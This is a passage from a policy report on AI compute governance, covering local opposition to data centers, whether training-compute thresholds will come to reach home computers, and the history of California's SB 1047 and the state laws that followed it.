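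Navigator's two results are the best evidence that opinion changed within a year. By September, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were opposed. The March result, reported in The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), suggests that much of the change had happened by spring, although it comes from a different pollster whose question is not perfectly comparable.

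Support for data centers falls sharply when they would raise electricity bills. In a Politico poll, 37% supported a new data center in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the project would add $5 to the monthly electricity bill, and to 12% at $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. An extra $5 a month is a small sum for most households, so people probably object as much to the unfairness of subsidizing some of the richest companies in the world as to the expense.

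The movement has allies on the left and the right. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium, and Sanders called for one the same month. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, proposed letting local governments refuse data centers. In early 2026 Republican Senator Josh Hawley joined Democrat Richard Blumenthal on a bill to make new data centers supply their own power. The House bill on data center costs also aimed to protect ratepayers.

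Local opponents of data centers have had more success than most critics of AI. Google and Microsoft withdrew proposals in Indiana and Wisconsin after residents objected. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, though most were only delayed. Towns and counties have also adopted moratoria. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, paused new data centers for a year, after a developer had withdrawn a proposal there.

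New York went furthest. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stops construction of "hyperscale" data centers, which hold thousands of servers, for up to a year while the state writes rules to protect its power grid and environment. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) calls it the first statewide moratorium in the country. The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium, but Hochul acted alone (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Her order was less restrictive than the bill, according to The Post-Journal's *Hochul to sign less restrictive data center delay* (2026). Even so, Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the affected projects at $10 billion.

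### Limiting compute by limiting buildings

A moratorium on data centers indirectly restricts compute. A site with 100 megawatts of power can run roughly 70,000 H100s, which at a realistic speed would perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks. If a state refuses to permit the site, nobody can train or run AI models there. A moratorium would also block data centers meant for hospital records or video streaming.

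A moratorium on new data centers is a very imprecise safety measure. It applies only to new buildings, whereas a compute threshold applies to any large training run in the jurisdiction. A laboratory in New York could immediately rent chips in Texas. One state's pause has little effect on national supply, since $10 billion is a small part of what the largest cloud companies spend on data centers in a year. If many states followed, companies would have less compute for everything, and they might well cut services for ordinary customers before they cut frontier research.

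Many opponents of data centers would accept a project that paid for its own power, used little water and made little noise, and most aren't asking for AI safety thresholds. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would address household electricity costs without limiting compute. Requiring safety tests for every large model would not reduce those costs.

Support for a ban dropped 19 points once the alternative included guardrails. The AI Policy Institute interprets this drop differently, arguing that voters most clearly oppose data centers without rules. But the guardrails combined safety requirements with transparency and job protections, such as retraining for workers, so the question can't show which of them persuaded people. The question also didn't mention electricity or water. A national sample may accept a regulated data center in principle more readily than the people who would live beside it.

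### Where the two causes join and conflict

Some politicians have combined the two causes. William Lawrence, who co-founded the climate group Sunrise Movement, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centers. He called for "a pause on the development of AI models and data center construction", according to Common Dreams. His reasons included bioweapons and rogue AI, and he argued that competing companies will not slow down unless the federal government makes them. Sanders has campaigned for both a data center moratorium and a ban on superintelligence.

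The alliance with data center opponents gives safety campaigners a local, visible issue and supporters in both parties. It is also risky for them, because most of the coalition may drop its opposition if a company meets the neighbors' demands, and the training run would still go ahead.

The two causes can also conflict directly. Because SB 27 would cap only the share of compute that goes to frontier research, it could encourage a laboratory to build more data centers for its customers. Residents fighting those data centers would have reason to prefer a limit on total compute. Safety campaigners want large training runs to happen where regulators can inspect them. A few enormous sites in the United States are easier to monitor than many smaller ones, or than sites in countries that welcome the investment with little scrutiny. If a moratorium moved the chips abroad, laboratories could continue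 developing the same models under weaker oversight.

### How right-to-compute sponsors responded

Supporters of right-to-compute laws see the opposition largely as a fear to overcome. Gizmodo quotes Adam Thierer as hoping other states would copy Montana's law "to counter the fear-based narratives". In New Hampshire, the House passed a right-to-compute bill, while proposed precautions for data centers failed.

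The sponsors' main concession is the nuisance exception, which treats stopping common-law nuisances from data centers as a compelling interest. Montana's act already included the exception in April 2025, before most of the rise in opposition, so it can't be a response to the 2026 campaigns. It more likely reflects earlier fights over noise from cryptocurrency mines.

The exception fits the current complaints poorly. It can cover noise, but usually not electricity bills or a secretive approval process. Whether it covers complaints about water is less clear. A neighbor whose well ran dry might have a claim, but a town worried about next summer's supply probably would not.

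Under these laws, a town or agency that imposed a temporary moratorium like New York's would face much the same legal risk as one that refused a permit. To reassure residents, sponsors could add electricity costs and water supply to the list of compelling interests. Local governments would then have a firmer basis for setting conditions on power and water, and the laws would still protect people with servers at home.

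## Whether rules for the largest systems come to reach ordinary computers

Most opponents of compute rules don't claim that today's thresholds cover home computers. They expect governments to lower the thresholds, or home computers to become powerful enough to reach them. An episode from the 1990s and some of the arithmetic support this expectation, but most changes governments have made to AI thresholds so far have loosened them.

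### A thousandfold in six years

A home graphics card working at 10^14 operations a second would need 3,200 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but about three years to reach 10^22. Ten cards would reach 10^22 in less than four months.

Memory is a further obstacle. A common rule for balancing a model's size against its training data implies that 10^22 FLOP would train a model of about nine billion parameters. Training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so this model would need about 146 gigabytes, while a good gaming card has 24 or 32. The card's owner would have to link several cards or accept much slower training. An enthusiast with perhaps $20,000 to spend could do it, but hardly anyone else would try.

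Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it will fall a thousandfold in about 6.3 years, so an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^22 in 2033. If a threshold stays at 10^25, developers will by then be able to build, without reporting anything, the kind of model that worried legislators. Lowering the threshold to keep up will bring it within range of enthusiasts' machines.

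Some supporters of strict limits describe the problem similarly. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts in *The Closing Window* that a ceiling on training would have to come down as methods improved. Barnett also thinks that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### How fast training is getting more efficient

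The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. In February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guessed that the training compute needed for a fixed ability falls about tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. At that rate, the thousandfold drop would take three years.

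Ho's figure was a rough guess, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Few companies publish their training compute, benchmarks go out of date quickly, and developers tune their models to do well on them. One critic argued that a faulty assumption in Ho's earlier work might have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Barnett's institute, gives higher estimates, between 16 and 60 times a year. They describe how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. Some of that speed probably comes from distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one, so a hobbyist could not match it without access to a frontier model.

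Falling prices for using AI do not directly measure changes in the compute needed for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites price declines of 9 to 900 times a year for a fixed level of performance. Part of the decline comes from cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and training small models for much longer than usual so that they can do a larger model's work. This longer training saves money later but uses more compute, so a price cut can bring a model closer to a compute threshold. After adjusting for hardware, Tadepalli estimates that better methods contribute about threefold a year for open models. Tadepalli's combined rate, about 2.5 times, gives half its weight to the cost of running models, so it is a poor substitute for an estimate based on training alone.

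Progress may have sped up since Ho's guess. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined results that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The results were measured in log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Larger training runs also improve prediction, so these figures are not rates of efficiency improvement, but the acceleration is a reason to doubt the lowest estimates.

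### Whether the gains reach small machines

A method that makes training ten times more efficient at a large laboratory may help much less on a home computer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, these innovations could account for less than a tenfold improvement. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as the training run grows. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in a run of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10^16. A home graphics card could finish the larger run in five minutes, so the researchers had to extrapolate a very long way to the largest training runs.

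In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 at a scale closer to what a hobbyist might attempt. They used up to 10^19 FLOP, which is about 28 hours on a home graphics card. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the six years, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times more efficient, or 1.9 times more efficient each year. The tests were fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, and the experiment left out everything developers do after pretraining.

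| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute for a fixed ability | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 times | 11 years |
| International AI Safety Report | 2 to 6 times | 10 to 3.9 years |
| Round figure used above | 3 times | 6.3 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times (range 2 to 50) | 3 years (range 10 to 1.8) |
| Catch-up estimate | 16 to 60 times | 2.5 to 1.7 years |

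Other evidence favors the faster rows. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mostly to more compute and finds that better methods matter most below the frontier. Some developers also need up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same ability. A company's private methods would presumably reach hobbyists late, but once they were public, the compute needed could drop suddenly.

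A compute cap could speed up the development of more efficient training methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers under a lasting limit on compute might find ways to make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a low cap, and it helps explain why the proposed international agreement would also restrict research.

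AI systems that do AI research might also raise the rate. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulation runs, they set off a self-sustaining acceleration without more chips or staff. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for training and experiments, which could be the tightest limit.

### Hooker's critique and small models

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. As Ansari summarizes it, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Better data and techniques can make a small model outperform a big one. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 did better than the slightly older Falcon, which had 180 billion parameters.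 Much of what a system can do also depends on how people use it after training. Hooker called the existing thresholds shortsighted and preferred ones that adjust automatically, used alongside other measures of risk.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) strengthens the critique. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to score 35% on a group of six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated the computing power needed to repeat real disinformation campaigns and scams with models of under 30 billion parameters. Most of these operations would run on a high-end Mac or a single older data-center chip. Ten of those chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would be enough for even his highest estimates.

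Puri also measured some legitimate jobs, including call transcription, spam detection and protein-structure prediction, and all of them took more computing power than the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the scammers would also stop much ordinary business and science.

Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns. The harms are also mostly fraud, sexual extortion and propaganda, which the police can investigate without knowing how many operations it took to train a model. His results are a strong argument against using compute limits to prevent everyday AI crime, but they are less relevant to thresholds for models that might help someone build a weapon.

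### Extra computation at run time

A trained model can also become more capable if it is allowed to reason for longer or try many times. Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in a model given this extra computation. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be above the EU's 10^23 guideline for general-purpose models, but below the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds that bring stricter safety duties.

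A home computer can do a lot of this extra work. A model with eight billion parameters uses about 1.6 × 10^10 operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Ten thousand attempts at a problem, each a thousand tokens long, would therefore take about 1.6 × 10^17 operations. A home graphics card running at full speed would finish them in about 27 minutes. Repeated attempts are most useful when the user can easily check which one worked, such as by running a program to see if it crashes. They are much less useful for designing a biological virus, because checking each design may require a laboratory.

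A government could try to close this gap by monitoring how people run models, but this would be far more intrusive than counting training runs. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and found that cloud companies already have the basic technology for 15 of them. These methods depend heavily on the cooperation of a company that runs the model for its customers. They would do little about a model on someone's own machine unless the government put monitoring software there, as Doctorow predicted would happen to general-purpose computers.

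### How defenders answer

Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. Heim and Koessler write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that thresholds are "one tool among many" and can't regulate advanced AI on their own. They see promise in "effective compute", which multiplies the operations in a training run by a factor for better methods. This is a sensible measure of ability, but a fixed threshold in effective compute is a threshold that falls in ordinary FLOP as methods improve, so it doesn't resolve the dilemma.

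Sastry and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also accept that better hardware and software will make compute rules less effective over time. They rely on their exemption for ordinary computing to protect consumers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise legislators to allow for changes to what a threshold measures as well as its numerical value.

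*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes one replacement for compute-based rules. Developers would compare their models by how well they predict text, and use the results in shared safety standards. Such a standard would apply equally to a developer who reached a given level with very little compute. But nobody can take the measurement before training begins, and all the developers would need the same test text, which none of them had trained on.

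Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A government that wants to examine the few most capable models in the world can raise the threshold as the frontier advances. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. A government that wants to prevent anyone from building a model above a certain level of danger has to lower the threshold. The slippery-slope argument is therefore much stronger against a worldwide halt than against a reporting rule.

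A test of the developer's size, like the spending test in SB 27, would partly solve the problem, because even a very low threshold would then leave hobbyists unregulated. But the test would also exempt a small developer with an unusually dangerous model.

### The export limits of the 1990s

Ordinary computers have already outgrown one US limit on computing power. In the 1990s exporters needed a license to sell fast computers to many countries, because foreign militaries could use them to design weapons. From 1996 the limit for about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India, was 2 billion theoretical operations a second for military buyers and 7 billion for civilian ones. Congress then required exporters to notify the government before selling those countries any computer above the lower limit.

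Apple's Power Mac G4, an expensive but ordinary desktop computer, passed that mark when it went on sale in 1999. Apple promptly ran an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. President Clinton had already announced in July that he would raise the 2,000 figure to 6,500, but Congress had six months to review the change, so it did not take effect until January 2000. By early 2002, President Bush had raised the licensing limit for those countries to 190,000.

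Objectors can fairly cite Apple's Power Mac G4 as proof that an export rule for supercomputers came to cover a desktop. Officials never lowered the rule's performance limit, but left it unchanged while computers got faster, then raised it repeatedly after the industry complained. Americans could buy the machine freely, and no owner had to register it.

Unlike officials in the 1990s, a government worried about AI capabilities has a reason to lower its compute limit, because a training run of 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model each year. A computer at the 1996 limit was no more dangerous in 1999, and it was much easier to buy elsewhere, which was a reason to raise the limit.

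### AI thresholds since 2023

| Rule | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| US performance limits on AI chips sold to China, October 2023 | New limits covered the RTX 4090 gaming card | Stricter |
| Biden's reporting lines for models and clusters, January 2025 | Trump rescinded the order | Removed |
| The AI Diffusion Rule's 10^26 line for exporting closed weights, May 2025 | The Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule | Removed in practice |
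| EU guideline for general-purpose models, 2025 | The Commission consulted on 10^22 in April and chose 10^23 in July | Looser |
| California's 10^26 line, 2025 | SB 53 kept SB 1047's number but reserved its fullest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Narrower |
| US review of chip sales to China, January 2026 | Officials became readier to license chips such as the H200 | Looser |
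| EU line for systemic risk | Still 10^25 in September 2026 | Unchanged |

The European guideline is the most informative case for hobbyists. Ten home graphics cards could have reached its initial threshold of 10^22 training operations in less than four months, but the Commission raised the threshold tenfold before the guideline took effect.

But a government that closes a loophole in rules for the largest systems may well affect products it wasn't thinking about. The RTX 4090 is the best example. Nvidia had complied with the first export limits by selling China chips with slower connections to one another. The Commerce Department responded by counting each chip's performance, and the new test covered the RTX 4090, a card that people bought to play games.

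The latest American proposals also lower the compute threshold rather than raise it. SB 27, AB 1 and Anthropic's draft federal bill all set it at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. No home computer comes near that, and two of the three drafts came from people who say they want to regulate only the largest developers.

An unchanged threshold can also cover more developers as spending grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10^26. Most of the companies that train them will be able to afford legal advice, but regulators who began with about a dozen developers may have to supervise many more, some of them much smaller than OpenAI.

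### What has reached ordinary owners

No compute rule for AI in the United States or the EU imposes a duty on anyone for owning a home computer. The proposals that come closest are part of the case for a worldwide halt. Besides the limit of 16 H100s, Barnett proposes that governments restrict direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent cloud computing power instead. This would not noticeably affect gamers, but a small laboratory might no longer be able to own its machines. Barnett also suggests that governments could ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic if developers learned to train dangerous models across many small clusters. That would affect the privacy of people who had never trained a model.

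Researchers could find out how soon this pressure will arrive by giving several teams 10^22 FLOP and the best public methods each year, then testing the resulting models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. If the models stayed weak in these areas for several years, legislators would have little reason to lower a threshold to that level. Legislators could expect thresholds to fail soon if the models improved sharply, and would then have to choose between much more intrusive rules and other defenses.

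AI law has not required controls in consumer chips either. Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining was a commercial decision, and the June text of the Chip Security Act exempts products that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers. Export rules did change what some consumers could buy, since Nvidia made a slower RTX 4090 for China, but buyers still controlled their cards. If the act passes, the Commerce Department's rules under it will be an early test of whether controls extend to consumer chips. A later test will come when an ordinary gaming card can do what an H100 does now, and officials have to decide whether to keep the exemption for consumer products.

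Ordinary users have already lost access to some downloadable models. In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2 under a license that withheld its image-reading versions from people and companies based in the EU, and it did the same with Llama 4 the next year. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mainly about using personal data for training, so it is weak evidence against compute thresholds, but it shows that a developer may respond to rules by withholding a model from a whole region. The Trump administration considered banning Chinese models but backed away. Its chip restrictions and Anthropic's defenses against distillation have delayed some Chinese models.

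The EU is the best place to test whether thresholds have the same effect, because its strictest duties also cover open models. Researchers could list every open model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, record which ones developers withheld from Europe, and do the same for models just below it. If developers withheld many more of the models above the threshold and cited the AI Act as their reason, that would provide the evidence that the open-development objection has so far lacked.

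## The fight over California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's SB 1047 is the best-documented test of what objections to a compute threshold can achieve. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later. Legislators published a dated text after each round of amendments, and the main opponents put their complaints in writing, so anyone can compare a complaint with the bill's wording at the time.

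State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two other advocacy groups sponsored it.

### What the final bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. At three dollars an hour for an H100 running at a realistic speed, 10^26 operations would cost about $210 million, so in 2024 the dollar test excluded almost no model that met the compute test. It would have exempted more models later, as prices fell and smaller companies could afford 10^26 operations.

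The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight. Before training began, a developer had to

- protect the model against theft and tampering
- be able to shut down the model and every copy it controlled
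- write a safety plan, publish it with any secrets removed, and follow it

The plan had to address the risk that others would modify the model. Before release, the developer had to test the model and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

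A company that modified someone else's covered model took on these duties only if its fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. When a customer bought enough computing power from a very large computing cluster to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to record who the customer was, how they paid and what they wanted it for, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

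Only the attorney general could enforce these duties in court. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for a later violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages. Wiener often pointed out that the large laboratories had already promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, but nobody could have fined them for breaking that promise.

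### February to July 2024

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed SB 1047 from the start, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. They had little effect at first, and the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

Start-ups were slower to object, although they had more reason to worry about the early text. The April 16 version set no minimum training cost. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much in 2024. As training methods improved, developers would have needed less compute to reach that performance, so the second clause would eventually have covered small developers. Amendments on June 5 removed that clause and added the $100 million minimum training cost.

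In June, Y Combinator organized a letter opposing the bill, and more than 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Andreessen Horowitz published its own letter. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, argued that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, just as they should regulate guided bombs rather than the electric motors that can go into both bombs and blenders.

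An Assembly committee amended the bill again that month. The California Chamber of Commerce had found a flaw in an exemption for harmless models. Developers had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, when there was nothing to test. The committee removed the exemption, which left every large model subject to the full duties. It also made outside audits compulsory, so not all the amendments favored the bill's opponents.

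On July 23 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It wanted the state to require companies to publish a safety plan without dictating its contents, and to hold a company liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so a new state agency might enforce the wrong ones. It also asked legislators to drop the customer checks and the criminal penalties, and to give companies 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours.

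### August

Opposition grew quickly in August. Andreessen Horowitz sent Wiener a 14-page letter on August 2, and it ran a website with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published an article against the bill. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it if it passed, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed it a day later. Meta warned that the bill would make California unattractive for AI development, and OpenAI argued that regulation should come from the federal government, according to ThePrint.

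These opponents were not entirely independent of one another. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign, points out that Pelosi cited Li and the members of Congress, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the same members. Counting the letters could therefore have led the governor to overestimate how many people had studied the bill's text.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, had endorsed the bill by July. The Service Employees International Union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it, and in September more than 120 people from the film industry urged Newsom to sign. Protection against digital replicas had been an issue in the actors' 2023 strike, so they already had reason to distrust AI companies, although the bill did not address replicas.

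### Prison, open source and start-ups

Y Combinator's letter falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill at the time required company officers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which means lying deliberately. Wiener (2024) explained in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that a wrong prediction about a model is not perjury.

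Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better version of the objection, arguing that an officer would have to swear to uncertain judgments, such as how likely a safety plan was to fail. Lawyers would advise the officer to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates long and uninformative. That is a good reason not to require safety reports under penalty of perjury, even if nobody would have gone to prison for an honest mistake.

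The claim that the bill would end open-source AI was too strong, but the April text gave open developers good reason to worry. It defined a shutdown as stopping all copies and derivatives of a model on machines in the possession of "a person", without specifying which person. If that included everyone who had downloaded the model's weights, a developer that had published them could not carry out a shutdown. In June the committee limited the duty for copies and modified versions to those the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz correctly replied in August that, as worded, the limit did not apply to the original "covered model". The practical difference was probably small, because the text classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative. The final version extended the limit to the original model.

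No public model had reached 10^26 operations by July 2024, so the bill would not have affected any open model then available, but it might have affected later ones. The California State Assembly's analysts noted that the original developer would remain responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations. They doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much modification by other people. Far less fine-tuning could start to change a model's behavior. OpenAI had reported that 50 to 100 examples, perhaps 200,000 tokens, were enough, while a leaked estimate put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as much.

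This was the open developers' best argument. The August amendments partly addressed it by requiring only reasonable care and by excluding harms that the original model had not "materially enabled". That resembles the marginal-risk test, since a developer would not be liable if an attacker could have caused the same harm just as easily without the model. But an open developer would still have had to consider what its model could do once someone removed the safeguards, and might have decided not to release the model.

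Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Under the bill's text, however, a person became a "developer" only by using a very large amount of computing. The firm correctly noted that the fine-tuning threshold had no dollar minimum, but the 3 × 10^25 operations it required would have cost about $63 million at the same H100 price. The firm added that many start-ups had raised more than $100 million, but the bill counted a company's spending on computing for one model, not the money it had raised from investors.

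Some complaints applied only to an earlier version of the bill. In *Setting the Record Straight*, the bill's supporters replied to members of Congress who thought developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The April version required developers to implement any relevant federal guidance, but the final version only required them to consider it.

### What the amendments removed

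Wiener accepted the largest set of changes on August 15. Calvin listed them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Amendments | Change | Objection it answered |
|---|---|---|
| June 5 | Added the $100 million test and dropped the clause on comparable performance | The bill would reach start-ups as training became cheaper |
| June, in committee | Limited shutdown to copies and modified versions the developer controlled | Open developers cannot recall published weights |
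| June, in committee | Removed the exemption a developer had to claim before training | Nobody can test a model that does not exist |
| August | Removed the penalty of perjury | Developers might face prison |
| August | Abolished the planned Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency | A new regulator would have too much power |
| August | Allowed civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat | The state would punish companies before anything went wrong |
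| August | Replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care" | Nobody can foresee everything a model might do |
| August | Added the $10 million test for fine-tuning | Small developers who adapt open models would have duties |
| August | Removed a rule on uniform prices for models and computing | The rule had little to do with safety and might distort the market |

Anthropic got much of what it had asked for, including the removal of the new division and the perjury penalty. The bill kept the customer checks, however, and did not allow more time to report incidents. In its August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own proposal, and said that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this.

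The amendments won over few of the other opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found substantial problems, and a writer at From the New World complained that Wiener could have made the same changes in April. That complaint was reasonable, because several of the worst provisions had stayed in the bill for months and hurt its reputation even after they were removed. Anthropic similarly told Newsom that the bill's backers had been slow to worry about needless burdens.

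### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 on August 28 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate approved the final text 29 to 9 the next day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and the venture capital association NVCA (2024) asked for a veto. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, five more than the bill had received.

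In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the threshold. A law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

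The first objection is essentially Sara Hooker's argument that training compute is a poor measure of danger. The argument is respectable, but it supports a broader law, which most of the bill's opponents did not want. The bill's April version would have covered some of the smaller models that worried Newsom, since it included any general model that performed well enough. Wiener removed that clause and added a cost test to reassure start-ups, and Newsom then vetoed the bill for covering only expensive models.

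Newsom's message did not mention open source or start-ups, but two weeks earlier he had told a technology conference in San Francisco that he worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open source.

### The expert report and three state laws

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Fei-Fei Li, one of SB 1047's most prominent critics, was one of the group's three leaders. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, nevertheless supported a good part of the bill. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders have more opportunity to test models. The group also accepted compute thresholds, with reservations.

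Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report. By then legislators in other states were also avoiding the most disputed parts of SB 1047. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan and found all three had dropped provisions such as SB 1047's liability for developers. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The New Republic reports that the law defines a catastrophe as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, twice the damage threshold in SB 1047.

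New York's legislators kept more of SB 1047 at first. The RAISE Act, which they passed in June 2025, would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment, which became law in March 2026, removed that ban. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the result as neatly aligned with California's law.

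Illinois went further than either state. Its SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law follows the other two but also requires an independent audit every year. The audits begin in 2028.

The table shows what became of SB 1047's main provisions.

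| SB 1047 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Second test: $100 million in training compute | $500 million in revenue, for the fullest duties | $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue, for most duties |
| Published safety plan | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Kept, usually within 15 days | Kept, within 72 hours | Kept, within 72 hours |
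| Whistleblower protection | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Annual outside audit | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, from 2028 |
| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Dropped | Passed, then removed | Dropped |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Separate threshold for fine-tuned models | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
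| Customer checks by cluster operators | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Penalty of 10% of training-compute cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### What the opponents won

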